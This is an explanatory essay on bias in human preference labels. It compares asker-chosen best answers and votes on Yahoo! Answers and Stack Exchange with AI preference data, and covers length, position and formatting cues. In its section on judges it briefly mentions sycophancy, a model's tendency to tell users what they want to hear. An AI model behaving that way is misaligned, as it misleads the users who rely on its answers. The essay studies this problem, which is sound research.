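# What asker-chosen best answers show about bias in human preference labels

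## Best answers, votes and AI preference labels

On a question-and-answer site, one person (the asker) posts a question, other users write answers, and the site records which answers people liked. Yahoo! Answers, which ran from 2005 to 2021, took questions on any subject. Stack Exchange is a network of sites on single subjects, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. On both, the asker could mark one answer as the best. Developers of AI language models collect similar records called preference labels, in which a person compares two or more answers and marks one as better. The developers then train models to write more answers like the ones people preferred.

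People can choose badly in both settings for the same reasons. Someone may pick an answer because it is long, appears at the top of the page, or agrees with them. A cue is a feature that can sway the choice without making the answer better. Bias is the systematic effect of a cue on choices between answers of equal quality.

The sites are useful for studying bias largely because their records are public. Researchers began studying these records almost at once. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Approaches for Community Question Answering* (Srba and Bielikova, 2016) reviewed 265 articles from 2005 to 2014. AI preference labels are much harder to inspect. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training models from human feedback, no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data together with its collection methods as of 2026.

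### How Yahoo! Answers picked a best answer

An asker on Yahoo! Answers posted a question under a category, and it stayed open for four days. After at least an hour, the asker could choose a best answer. If the asker did not, other users chose one by vote, as Slate described at the time; Yahoo! ended that vote in 2014. An answer earned its author two points, and a best answer earned ten. For most of the site's life, the choice of best answer was final and closed the question to new answers.

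A "best answer" in the Yahoo! archive may have been chosen by the asker or by a vote among strangers, so a study that pools both kinds measures a mixture of askers' and voters' preferences.

The number of answers to choose from varied a lot. *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers* (Adamic, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) reports 8,452,337 answers to 1,178,983 questions in a month of activity, or about seven per question. Chemistry questions drew about two answers on average, and questions about baby names drew 24. The meaning of "best" also varied, because some askers wanted a fact, some wanted advice, and some wanted a conversation, such as one in the celebrity category about whether Angelina Jolie or Jennifer Aniston is the better actress.

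One of their examples shows why bias is hard to infer from a single choice. An asker wanted to know how to open a binary file in the C programming language, which header file to include, how to find the file's size, and how to copy some of its bytes into memory. One reply named the function that opens the file and the setting to use. The asker picked the other, which gave several lines of code covering all four questions. The winning answer was both longer and more complete, so a preference for either length or quality would have produced the same choice.

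### Acceptance and votes on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange records both the asker's choice and the votes, so a researcher can compare them on the same question. The asker may mark one answer as accepted, which puts a check mark next to it, and can move or remove the mark at any time. According to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the site for discussing the network, askers must wait 15 minutes after posting before accepting an answer, and 48 hours before accepting their own. Accepting someone else's answer normally gives its author 15 points of reputation, the network's measure of a user's standing, and gives the asker 2.

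Voters are the other users who vote answers up or down, and an answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Voting up has traditionally required 15 reputation and voting down 125, although Stack Overflow (2025) introduced "free votes" for users below those thresholds. Meta Stack Exchange lists a threshold of 1 point for either vote on sites in their first, private trial phase. Accepting an answer has no reputation threshold, so a newcomer can award the check mark before earning ordinary voting rights.

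Votes also build the reputation that lets users edit and close other people's posts, as Stack Overflow explained in *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010). They usually determine the order of answers on the page too. Stack Overflow has sorted answers by score since 2021, while other sites in the network pin the accepted answer to the top unless their users ask for a change, according to the announcement on Meta Stack Exchange.

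The meaning of acceptance is less clear. Stack Overflow's *OK, Now Define "Answered"* (2008) presented it as a social convention that completes the exchange between asker and answerer. In *Accepted answers*, a Meta Stack Exchange user later pointed out that the site's own wording conflicted: the text over the check mark described the accepted answer as the best one, while the "About" page said acceptance only meant that the answer worked. The FAQ tells askers to accept whichever answer was "most helpful to you, personally". One commenter there disagreed and tries to accept the best answer to the question as written. Askers who follow the FAQ and askers like this commenter apply different rules, and the data do not record which rule anyone applied.

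The data also do not show when askers changed their minds without updating the site. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, a help page for the company's workplace product, warns that many users never return to accept an answer, or do not move the mark when a better answer arrives.

Some users object to giving the asker a special say. Baker (2020), in *Accepted Answer?*, a post on the rival platform Codidact, called acceptance a "super vote" and asked why the first person to have a problem should endorse one solution for everyone who has it later. Baker separated three reasons for an upvote: the voter tried the solution and it worked, the voter is an expert and agrees, or the voter has heard the answer before and assumes it is right. Acceptance roughly matches the first reason, while an ordinary upvote could reflect any of the three.

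The best reply to Baker came from a commenter on Meta Stack Exchange, when Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers. The commenter argued that the asker is the one with a motive to test a solution, while people without the problem often upvote whatever looks convincing. Another user there thought the asker was the least qualified to judge. Both can be right, because an asker can test whether a fix works without understanding it.

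Askers and voters sometimes disagree sharply. Stack Overflow gives a "Populist" badge to users whose top-scoring answer has more than double the score of an accepted answer that scored above 10. Twenty-one users earned the badge in February 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). We can learn little from this count about how common disagreement is, because the badge's conditions are strict. In some of these cases the asker made no mistake, because the technology changed after they chose.

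### How people make preference labels

A preference label starts with a prompt, the text that someone gives a language model. The model writes two or more answers, and a labeller (anyone who produces preference labels, paid or not) marks which is better. Lambert describes a five-point scale for this judgement, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers generally reduce the result to a binary choice before training, so slight and strong preferences for A are recorded the same way.

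The chosen answer in a preference label only has to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong or both right. Acceptance works in much the same way. The FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange suggests that askers with no suitable answer consider accepting the best one they received.

Professional workforces produce the labels for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, the developer pays about $500,000, receives weekly batches over six weeks, and expects to throw out more of the early batches than the late ones. The two sides first agree on detailed instructions. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook that outsiders rarely see these instructions. OpenAI's 2022 instructions for its InstructGPT models were an early exception. Developers also use labels written by AI models, in proportions they do not disclose.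 For tasks such as mathematics, they can automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

Ordinary users supply judgements as well. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. Other chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. On Arena, a public site for comparing models, visitors choose between two answers or declare a tie. A company may train on these judgements or only use them to compare models, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

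### From choices to scores

To learn from pairs of answers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a number r, and the gap between two numbers determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A has r = 2 and answer B has r = 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. With equal scores the prediction is 50 in 100, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

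A reward model is trained on many preference labels to score any answer, including answers nobody has labelled. Preference fine-tuning then adjusts a language model to write answers that score well. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model for this step, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference data without a reward model.

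The same arithmetic shows how bias enters the scores. If labellers compare pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, and pick the long one 73 times in 100, the best-fitting scores give the long answer one extra point. The formula has no separate term for quality, so that point looks the same as one earned by being more accurate. Lambert makes the more general complaint that one number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the labeller's culture and the interface they used.

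### Four kinds of judge

How far findings about the sites apply to AI preference labels depends on how similar the sites' users are to the labelers, and on what each group sees when choosing.

| Judge | What they know | What they see | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker on a site | Their own problem, and whether a solution worked if they tried it; often little about the subject | Every answer so far, with its author, its votes and its place on the page | A fix, advice or conversation, depending on the question |
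| Voter | Sometimes a lot about the subject; only as much about the asker's situation as the asker wrote down | The same page, including the current score and any check mark | A useful archive, or just to back an answer they agree with |
| Paid labeller | The developer's instructions; subject knowledge varies | Two or more answers side by side, normally without other people's verdicts | To follow the instructions and get paid |
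| Chatbot user | Their own problem and their own opinions | One answer with thumbs, or two answers to choose between | To get on with whatever they were doing |

Paid labellers resemble voters more than askers, since they mostly judge answers to problems they do not have. The distinction is less clear in Anthropic's early interface, where the labeller held the conversation with the model and then chose between its answers. These labellers asked the questions, but without an asker's need for the answers. Someone who invents a question about a broken program, for example, has no program to run the answer on. Lambert lists as open questions whether labels made at work transfer to end users and whether labellers follow the instructions or their own values.

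The right judge also depends on what the developer wants the label for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can then overrule them freely. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative group whose decision counts because of who they are. The role affects what should count as a bias. A taste for long answers is an error to remove if the labels are evidence about which answer is true, but it might be a legitimate instruction if they are a public's decision about how a chatbot should write. An asker has something close to authority on whether an answer helped, but much less on whether it was correct.

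The asker's closest counterpart today is the chatbot user who clicks thumbs up or down or votes between two answers. Both wrote the question, have a real use for the answer, and hold opinions that an answer can flatter. But a Stack Exchange asker has at least 15 minutes to try a solution and can change the choice later, whereas a chatbot user can click as soon as the answers appear. The asker also chooses among answers from different people, which can differ widely. The two ChatGPT answers that Lambert reproduces from personal use were very close in content, which makes the choice between them noisy. A thumb rating applies to only one answer, so developers cannot use it directly in the Bradley–Terry formula, although they have other training methods that accept it.

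Chatbot users normally see no votes or author reputations, so findings about those cues should carry over less well than findings about length or agreement. But chatbot interfaces have other cues, such as reply speed. Lambert notes that users can think a model is less intelligent when it replies too fast, even though they want faster answers.

AI developers have not settled whether the person who asks a question should also judge the answers. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question, which reflects a worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Having someone else choose might reduce sycophancy, but it would slow down conversations with several turns. These usually continue from the answer the labeller chose, so the asker would have to wait for another person to choose before each reply.

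## Whether the chosen answer is the best one

An asker who accepts a long answer from the top of the page may have picked it for its length, for its position, or because it was the best one there. The Bradley–Terry formula allows only for quality, so measuring bias takes a second term:

P(A chosen) = σ(quality gap + weight × cue gap)

The quality gap is how much better A is than B, on the same scale as the scores r. The cue gap is how much more of the cue A has, such as 200 extra words or two places higher on the page. The weight converts the cue into points of quality. A cue biases a chooser if its weight is not zero.

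In a hypothetical pair, answer B is better than answer A by 0.5, so the quality gap is −0.5. If no cue affects the choice, people pick A, the worse answer, with probability σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. If A is longer and its length adds 0.8 in its favour, the sum is 0.3, and people pick A with probability σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57.

### Bias, random error and taste

Even without the cue, people in this example pick the worse answer, A, 38 times in 100. These are random errors, made when people misread, skim or cannot tell two close answers apart. *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) models choices on Stack Exchange with nearly the same formula, but divides everything inside the brackets by a noise parameter. Doubling the noise in the invented pair raises A's share from 38% to 44%, but no amount of noise can raise it above 50%, as the cue did.

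The difference matters most when someone combines many choices, because more labels reduce random error but make a biased result more certain. Suppose 101 people judge the pair independently and the majority decides. Without the cue, the majority picks B about 99 times in 100. With the cue, it picks A about 93 times in 100.

Taste is hard to separate from bias, because askers know their own needs best. Someone repairing a server may want one line that works, while a student with the same error message may want three paragraphs on why it occurred. They can accept different answers and both choose well. Stack Overflow's *Why can't I accept my own answer?* (2008) likewise says that the choice is the asker's, even if the community disagrees.

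So the quality gap between two answers depends on who is asking and why. For the student, length that adds explanation belongs in the quality term, but for the person at the server it adds nothing, and if it sways them anyway it belongs in the cue term. A practical test is whether choosers would stand by their choice after learning what influenced it. The student would, but hardly anyone would defend accepting an answer because it appeared first on the page.

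Adamic and colleagues suspected that the quality that makes an answer win varies by category. It might be agreement with the asker in a discussion category and wit in an entertainment category. Rewarding wit is reasonable in a category for jokes, but rewarding agreement is harder to justify, since an asker can enjoy an answer that agrees with them and still be worse off for believing it. An asker's preference also doesn't determine whether a factual claim is correct. Someone asking about a drug may reasonably prefer a kind reply to a blunt one, but the kind reply may still give the wrong dose.

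### Why the logs cannot settle it

Site logs record which answer the asker chose and many features of every answer, but they do not measure quality. Features that askers might use as cues, such as length, often go along with quality. For example, the accepted answer about binary files in C was longer than its rival partly because it covered more of the question.

Suppose each extra hundred words makes an answer better by k on average, and choosers also give each hundred words an undeserved weight w. The formula then contains (k + w) × length gap, and we can estimate only the sum from the logs. A sum of 0.8 is equally consistent with pure bias (k = 0, w = 0.8), no bias (k = 0.8, w = 0), or people giving long answers less credit than they deserve (k = 1, w = −0.2). Adding a million more questions from the same site would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but the split between k and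 w would remain as uncertain as before.

A regression reduces the problem by comparing answers that match on other recorded features. Burghardt and colleagues fitted regressions to votes and acceptances from 250 Stack Exchange communities, with features such as readability, number of links and the author's reputation. If long answers won only because experienced users wrote them, including reputation should shrink the apparent effect of length. But none of these features measures whether an answer is correct. In *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), an earlier version of the same study, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate the effects of cues from those of quality, and call for a laboratory study that controls quality.

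A natural experiment relies on an accident or rule that changes the cue but not the quality of the answers. When Burghardt and colleagues collected their data, Stack Exchange showed answers with equal scores in random order, so across thousands of ties, the upper and lower answers should be equally good on average. If people chose the upper ones more often, position would have to be the reason. But a result from tied answers might not apply to an answer that leads by 50 votes. The check mark that appears when an answer is accepted provides a looser natural experiment. The study found that voters favoured an accepted answer more after acceptance than before, but late voters may differ from early ones.

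In a randomised experiment, the researcher sets the cue, for example by showing the same answer first to half the participants and last to the rest, or with 3 votes to half and 30 to the others. This gives a clean estimate of how much weight those participants give the cue in that task. However, the participants rarely need the answer themselves, and some cues are hard to change alone. The researcher can move an answer up the page without changing its text, but lengthening it usually adds information, so testing length requires writing padding that adds none.

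Independent judges can estimate the quality gap by rating the answers themselves, ideally without knowing which one won. The estimate is less reliable if the judges disagree among themselves or share the asker's bias toward long answers, as they may. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers marked errors and other faults in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, sentence by sentence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after they and their colleagues merged and redefined categories. Labelling 517 answers took about 216 hours, or roughly 25 minutes per answer, which helps explain why most comparisons of this kind are small.

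### Askers against outside judges

In an early study of Yahoo! Answers, Adamic and colleagues sampled 100 questions each from the Programming, Cancer and Celebrity categories and coded how well the replies answered them. The chosen answer was usually the one the researchers also thought best. When it wasn't, it could still be their second or third choice.

This suggests that askers rarely choose very bad answers, but the researchers gave no percentages, and a place in the top three is a low bar. Cancer questions drew about five replies each, so a random pick would land in the top three 60% of the time. The judges were information and computer scientists, who could assess programming answers better than cancer answers. The researchers left a comparison with subject experts for later.

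The near misses do show a problem with treating every loss as evidence of a bad answer. If a question attracts three good answers, two of their authors lose. Someone who always answers well will therefore lose often, especially in categories where questions draw many replies. Binary preference labels have the same weakness when both answers are good.

The same study contains an indirect test of whether best answers reflect knowledge. If they do, people who stick to a few subjects should win more often than people who answer everything, at least where the questions have factual answers. Adamic and colleagues correlated how widely each user's answers were scattered across subjects with the user's share of best answers. The correlation was −0.22 in the computing and science categories, −0.13 in Family & Relationships, and −0.01 in Sports. Specialists therefore did better in computing and science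 but had almost no advantage in Sports. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation, although noise from close contests would shrink any real effect. Specialists may also write longer answers, so the pattern does not rule out bias.

Professionals often disagreed with users about which health answer was best. In *Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites* (Chu, Huang and colleagues, 2018), registered nurses and library professionals judged 238 answers from Yahoo! Answers, 126 in English and 112 in Chinese. The users' best answers matched the professionals' choices 60% of the time, and 46% of all the answers were of poor quality. How poor a match 60% is depends on the number of answers per question, since a random pick would match half the time with two answers and a fifth of the time with five.

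The mismatches also include differences in taste as well as mistakes. The professionals used eight criteria, including accuracy, completeness and verifiability, but none covered comfort or sympathy. A mismatch could therefore come from an asker who believed bad advice or from one who chose the reply that made a diagnosis easier to bear. Chu and colleagues think this mixture may be part of the problem, and suggest separating medical advice from social support.

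*Quality of Health Answers in Social Q&A* compared how librarians, nurses and users of Yahoo! Answers rated the same 400 health answers from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. The librarians and nurses gave lower ratings than the users on most criteria, but the three groups did not differ significantly on politeness or empathy. The two expert groups mostly agreed with each other, except that nurses rated the credibility of sources higher.

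Worrall and Oh's study, *The place of health information and socio-emotional support in social questioning*, cannot show that any asker chose wrongly, because the raters never saw the losing answers. Each group had 40 members, who rated ten answers apiece. All 400 answers were best answers of at least 30 words. The users who rated them had asked health questions on the site, but not the ones answered here.

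A rater can give lower ratings and still have the same preferences. If a nurse rates every answer one point lower than a user does, they still rank the answers identically and would make the same choice between any two. But strictness alone does not explain the ratings well, because a uniformly strict rater would also have given lower ratings for politeness and empathy.

The raters' written comments fit the idea that experts and users look for different things. Nearly two thirds of the librarians and nearly half of the nurses mentioned the answers' sources, compared with fewer than a fifth of the users. Twelve nurses but only four users mentioned accuracy. Users commented most often on style, and one considered personal experience "a source in itself". Effort may explain some of the gap. In Worrall and Oh's pretests, librarians and nurses spent about three times as long on the task as users,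 so a user who took more time might have rated more like a nurse.

### Errors the chooser cannot see

People can reward a difference between answers only if they notice it, and security flaws are hard to notice because insecure code often runs well. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, collected Stack Overflow answers from 2008 to 2017 that contained Java security code. They kept answers whose code also appeared, in similar form, elsewhere on the site, and checked that code by hand against a list of known weaknesses. Of 1,429 answers, 785 were secure and 644 were insecure.

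Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so the check mark was essentially no guide to security. When the researchers ranked all the answers by score, they found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.97). Insecure answers did have a higher average score, 14 against 5 for secure ones, but a few very popular answers can pull up an average. Chen and colleagues rely on the averages when they describe users as more attracted to insecure answers. For scores, their ranking test supports the weaker claim that votes did not separate secure code from insecure code.

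Askers can try a solution and still miss that it is insecure. A program that connects to a server should check the server's certificate to confirm the server's identity. If the check fails, the program stops with an error. A much-copied piece of code removes the error by switching off the check. The asker's program then runs, but an attacker who intercepts the connection can pose as the server. Chen and colleagues found 32 near-identical copies of such code in answers, 13 of which askers had accepted. In 25 cases, neither the answer nor the comments mentioned the danger.

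Here, testing an answer on a real problem favors the insecure code, because it passes with less effort than a proper fix. This undermines the usual argument for trusting askers, which is that they can run such a test. In terms of the formula, the quality gap that choosers perceive leaves out security. When people can't see the difference that matters, they choose by what they can see, so cues have more influence.

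The study compares answers across the site, most of them to different questions, so it does not show that askers turned down secure code in favour of insecure code. The insecure answers appeared on pages with about twice as many views on average, which could raise their scores without anyone preferring them. Some also had longer to collect votes, and some became insecure by the researchers' standard only when new weaknesses were discovered. In one case, an asker accepted a 2011 answer that used DES, an old encryption method. Commenters pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure alternative in 2013, after the asker had made the choice.

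Kabir and colleagues tested whether readers notice errors in ChatGPT's answers. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compared these answers with human ones from Stack Overflow. The researchers gave both answers the same formatting and randomised their order. Participants could run the code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They preferred the human answer in 65% of the 56 comparisons and ChatGPT's in the other 35%. They failed to recognise incorrect answers in 39% of cases, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained errors.

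ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions in the test, so participants who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong answer about 63% of the time when they chose ChatGPT's answer. With so few comparisons, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. The 77% figure is therefore weak evidence that participants preferred wrong answers, but it does suggest that correctness did not guide them much when they sided with ChatGPT.

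Ten of the twelve participants named correctness as the main factor in their preferences. Seven said they missed errors because ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. Participants also correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so their opinions of ChatGPT could have affected their choices even though the answers were formatted identically.

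Time probably mattered as well. Each participant got through about five questions in 20 minutes, or about four minutes to read, check and rate two answers. The researchers who decided what counted as an error had spent about 25 minutes on each answer. Some of the errors participants missed may be ones that few people would find in four minutes.

Like these participants, paid labellers judge two answers to someone else's question in limited time. The study used GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, so its error rate (52% of the 517 answers contained at least one mistake) is a poor guide to current models. The findings about readers' behaviour are probably less dated. As models make fewer crude mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to catch in a few minutes, although an experiment with one old model cannot establish that.

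### Are votes a better standard than acceptance?

Burghardt and colleagues conclude that the most upvoted answers may be a better gold standard of quality than accepted answers, which earlier studies had often used. Their model predicted askers' choices better than it predicted votes cast before acceptance. The two features with the largest coefficients were an answer's position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question. The researchers infer that askers rely more on simple cues than voters do. They also suspect that askers, who need no minimum reputation to choose, are less able to recognise a good answer.

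The 2016 version also reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and its acceptance, which Burghardt and colleagues call surprisingly low. The corresponding passage of the published article leaves out the figure. The correlation doesn't measure how often askers and voters agree, so it doesn't show that they rarely do.

It probably does not measure that. Scores depend heavily on how many people visit a question, and this can hide agreement about which answer is best. Consider four invented answers to two questions:

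| Question | Answer | Score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | A | 100 | Yes |
| Popular | B | 90 | No |
| Obscure | C | 3 | Yes |
| Obscure | D | 1 | No |

Both askers accepted the highest-scoring answer to their question, so askers and voters agree. Yet the correlation between score and acceptance across the four answers is only 0.06, because C was accepted with 3 points while B, with 90, was not. Burghardt and colleagues do not state whether they compared answers within each question. The share of questions on which the accepted answer also has the highest score would be more informative.

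The claim that askers rely more on cues than voters do also has problems. Stack Exchange placed answers with higher scores nearer the top, so position partly reflects what voters already thought. An asker who accepts the top answer may be choosing by position, or may have read every answer and agreed with the voters. Position predicts the choice equally well in both cases. Agreement with voters does not seem to be evidence that voters are the better judges.

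A larger coefficient for askers doesn't necessarily mean a larger bias, because each coefficient in the regression is a weight divided by the noise in people's choices. Suppose askers and voters both give position a weight of 1, but the noise is 1 for voters and 0.5 for askers, who have tried the solutions. The regression would show a coefficient of 2 for askers and 1 for voters, even though both groups give position the same weight. Votes also come from many people with different reasons for voting, which would make them harder to predict even if every voter judged badly.

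Burghardt and colleagues also suggest that voters may look for informative, general answers, while askers look for whatever solves their problem. The same passage of the 2016 version doesn't include this explanation. In that case the two groups are judging different things, and neither group's choices are a faulty measure of the other's. *The Synergy between Voting and Acceptance of Answers on StackOverflow* (Gantayat, Dhoolia and colleagues, 2015) fits this explanation, since it describes helping people who ask as the site's primary goal and documenting common problems as a secondary one. Acceptance is closer to the first goal and votes are closer to the second.

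Votes also have weaknesses. Voters see answers in the same order as askers do, they are also swayed by the check mark, and most have never had the asker's problem. Security is the only subject here where researchers checked answers against a fixed technical standard, and vote scores were no better than acceptance at identifying the answers that met it.

Burghardt and colleagues are right that an accepted answer should not count as the best one by default. Their case for using votes instead is much weaker, and in 2016 they left the direct test to future work. In that test, qualified people would try both the accepted answer and the top-scoring answer to questions where the two differ, without knowing which is which. They would need to try them on the asker's own problem and on the variations that later readers bring. The accepted answer could easily work better on the asker's problem while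 the top-scoring answer works better on the variations.

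## Preference for longer answers

Longer answers tend to win on Yahoo! Answers, on Stack Exchange and in AI preference labels. "Length" means three different things across studies, so whether this is a bias depends on which of these people are rewarding.

The simplest measure of an answer's length is its word count. Word share is an answer's fraction of all the words written in reply to a question. Relevant content is how much of an answer the asker can use. For example, a 300-word answer that uses 200 words to restate the question has only 100 words of relevant content. Its word share is 75% if the only other answer has 100 words, and 10% if there are nine other answers of 300 words each.

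An asker who rewards relevant content is choosing well, so relevant content belongs in the quality gap in the previous section's formula. Word count and word share are cues. Large studies measure one of these cues instead of content, because a computer can count words but judging content takes a careful reader.

### Length and best answers on Yahoo! Answers

Adamic and colleagues tried to predict best answers in three categories: Programming, where many questions are factual; Marriage, where people mostly want advice; and Wrestling, where they mostly want discussion. For each category they took a random set of answers, half of them chosen as best, and left out any that was the only answer to its question. A logistic regression that used only answer length was correct about 62% of the time in all three categories, compared with 50% for random guessing.

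The full model also used the number of answers to the question and the author's record in the category (how many answers they had posted, and how many had been chosen as best). Its accuracy was 73% in Programming and 69% in both Marriage and Wrestling. Length and the number of answers to the question were the strongest predictors.

Adamic and colleagues read the 62% as a preference among askers for longer replies. However, voters picked some of these best answers, so the preference may be partly theirs. The sets also mix answers to different questions. A question with twenty answers supplies one winner and nineteen losers, so most losers come from questions with many answers. If people write less when a question already has many answers, losers will be shorter on average even if nobody prefers longer answers.

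This can't be the whole explanation, because length remained a significant predictor in the full model, which includes the number of answers. But the 62% figure is based on length alone, so it doesn't adjust for the number of answers.

### Word share on Stack Exchange

Burghardt and colleagues used a much larger data set, covering 250 Stack Exchange communities from August 2009 to September 2014. The 2016 version of the study reports 23 million votes, but the totals in the published article add up to about 34.7 million. The researchers kept only questions with an accepted answer and at least one other answer.

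For each vote or acceptance, they recorded up to twelve features of every answer just before the choice, including word count, word share, position on the page, score and age. They converted most features to percentiles to make the coefficients comparable. They fitted penalised logistic regressions, which shrink the coefficients of features that add little and so reduce the risk of fitting chance patterns. They trained the models on choices made before 2014 and tested them on choices made in 2014.

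The researchers fitted separate regressions for technical communities, non-technical communities and "meta" boards, where users discuss a site's own policies. They also separated acceptances from votes cast before and after acceptance. They split the data further by how many answers were on the page at the time, from 2 to 20, because this affected people's behaviour more than anything else they examined.

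Word share was one of the two strongest features, and its coefficient was larger for askers than for voters. The coefficient for word count was slightly negative, so people seem to prefer slightly shorter answers, if anything. Burghardt and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that people respond to how much of the page an answer fills. They argue that if long answers won because they were more informative, a higher word count should help too.

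I find this argument weak, because the word-count coefficient only measures what word count adds once the regression already includes word share. Consider four invented answers to two questions:

| Question | Answer | Words | Word share | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A | 60 | 60% | Yes |
| Simple | B | 40 | 40% | No |
| Complicated | C | 600 | 60% | Yes |
| Complicated | D | 400 | 40% | No |

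Both askers accepted the longer answer. Word share predicts both choices perfectly, and adding word count doesn't improve the prediction. Word count alone does worse, because A won with 60 words and D lost with 400. Each asker accepts only one answer, so the answers to the complicated question can't win more often on average just because they are all long. The word-count coefficient should therefore be close to zero whether askers choose by length alone or by relevant content, and a slightly negative value is not evidence that they like short answers.

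The researchers also argue that the coefficient for word share grew with the number of answers, except on meta boards. They suggest that people faced with many answers stop reading them all and pick one that stands out. This is plausible, but some of the growth may come from how they measured share. An answer that is 50% longer than its only rival has 60% of the words to the rival's 40%, a gap of 20 points. If it is 50% longer than each of nine rivals, the gap is only about 5 points. The same preference may then produce a larger coefficient in a regression. Burghardt and colleagues responded to a similar objection by including word count alongside word share, but that does not change the scale of the share measure.

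Removing word share from the model also had little effect on its predictions for technical communities, which supplied about 90% of the questions, or for meta boards. A feature can have a large coefficient and still add little to the predictions if other features carry the same information. For instance, long answers may get more votes and so move up the page, in which case position and score already reflect much of their advantage.

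### Effort and completeness

A long answer may be better because it is more complete, or it may show only that its author made an effort. Effort doesn't make an answer better, but an asker who cannot judge the content might sensibly guess that someone who wrote 400 words knows more than someone who wrote 40.

Adamic and colleagues found that length predicted best answers about as accurately in Programming as in Wrestling. If length mattered only because longer answers were more complete, I would expect it to predict better in Programming, where an answer can leave out a necessary step. The similar accuracy is mild evidence that askers favor effort or length itself, although a fuller argument may also be more enjoyable in a discussion.

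The effort explanation applies poorly to AI. A long answer on a website takes its author time, so its length is some evidence of how much they cared. A language model can write 400 words almost as easily as 40, and can learn to do so if labellers reward length. A labeller who applies the same rule of thumb to a chatbot's answers is therefore relying on weak evidence.

Long answers may also impress people partly by how they look on a screen. In a controlled experiment, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people who listened to answers were less sensitive to length than people who read them. This fits that explanation, but listeners also can't skim, so they may value the extra content just as much as readers do while resenting the time it takes.

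### Choosing between two answers

Most AI preference labels compare only two answers. The longer answer always has more than half the words, and adding words to one answer while the other stays the same raises both its word count and its share of the words. A researcher can still compare pairs of different total lengths, where the same lead in words produces different shares. A 100-word lead gives the longer answer 75% of the words when the answers have 150 and 50 words, but about 53% when they have 1,000 and 900.

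Longer answers win more often in human preference labels too, by margins that vary a lot between data sets, although we might expect length to matter less there. A labeller comparing two answers has less need of a shortcut than an asker choosing among twenty, and on most Stack Exchange communities the coefficients for word share were smaller when there were fewer answers.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,865 human choices from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Preferred answers averaged 192 words, 20% more than the 160-word average for rejected ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer on average in the human preferences it examined. By contrast, annotators in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, favoured the longer answer in 85.6% of Hindi comparisons when judging relevance.

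Some of the variation probably comes from how long the answers already are. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. Among the shorter half of answers, a length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 45% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a 59% chance instead of 50%. Among the longer half, the odds were only 6% higher, equivalent to a chance of about 51.5%. People may notice the relative difference in length, or short answers may leave out more of what people need.

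The closest AI counterpart to a page of competing answers is PRISM, a data set in which participants wrote a prompt, received up to four answers from different models and rated each from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same prompt, so they avoided mixing different questions as the Yahoo! Answers study did. Before the conversations, participants had rated in a survey how much qualities such as factuality and helpfulness mattered to them. Length, formatting, refusal language and other features missing from the survey were linked to answer ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the surveyed qualities were.

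Chen, Zheng and Zhu also found that participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, while those who asked for longer answers gave it more. At least some of the preference for length is therefore one that people are aware of and would endorse. Averaging across all participants would hide these differences. If the pooled ratings favour long answers overall, a reward model trained on them would favour long answers even for people who had asked for short ones.

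### Lists, bold text and emoji

Chatbots format their answers heavily, and labellers tend to pick the more heavily formatted answer. Zhang and colleagues compared human choices from Arena with choices by GPT-4, an OpenAI model that researchers have often used as a judge in place of people. The GPT-4 choices come from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers.

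| Feature | Arena, preferred | Arena, rejected | GPT-4, preferred | GPT-4, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
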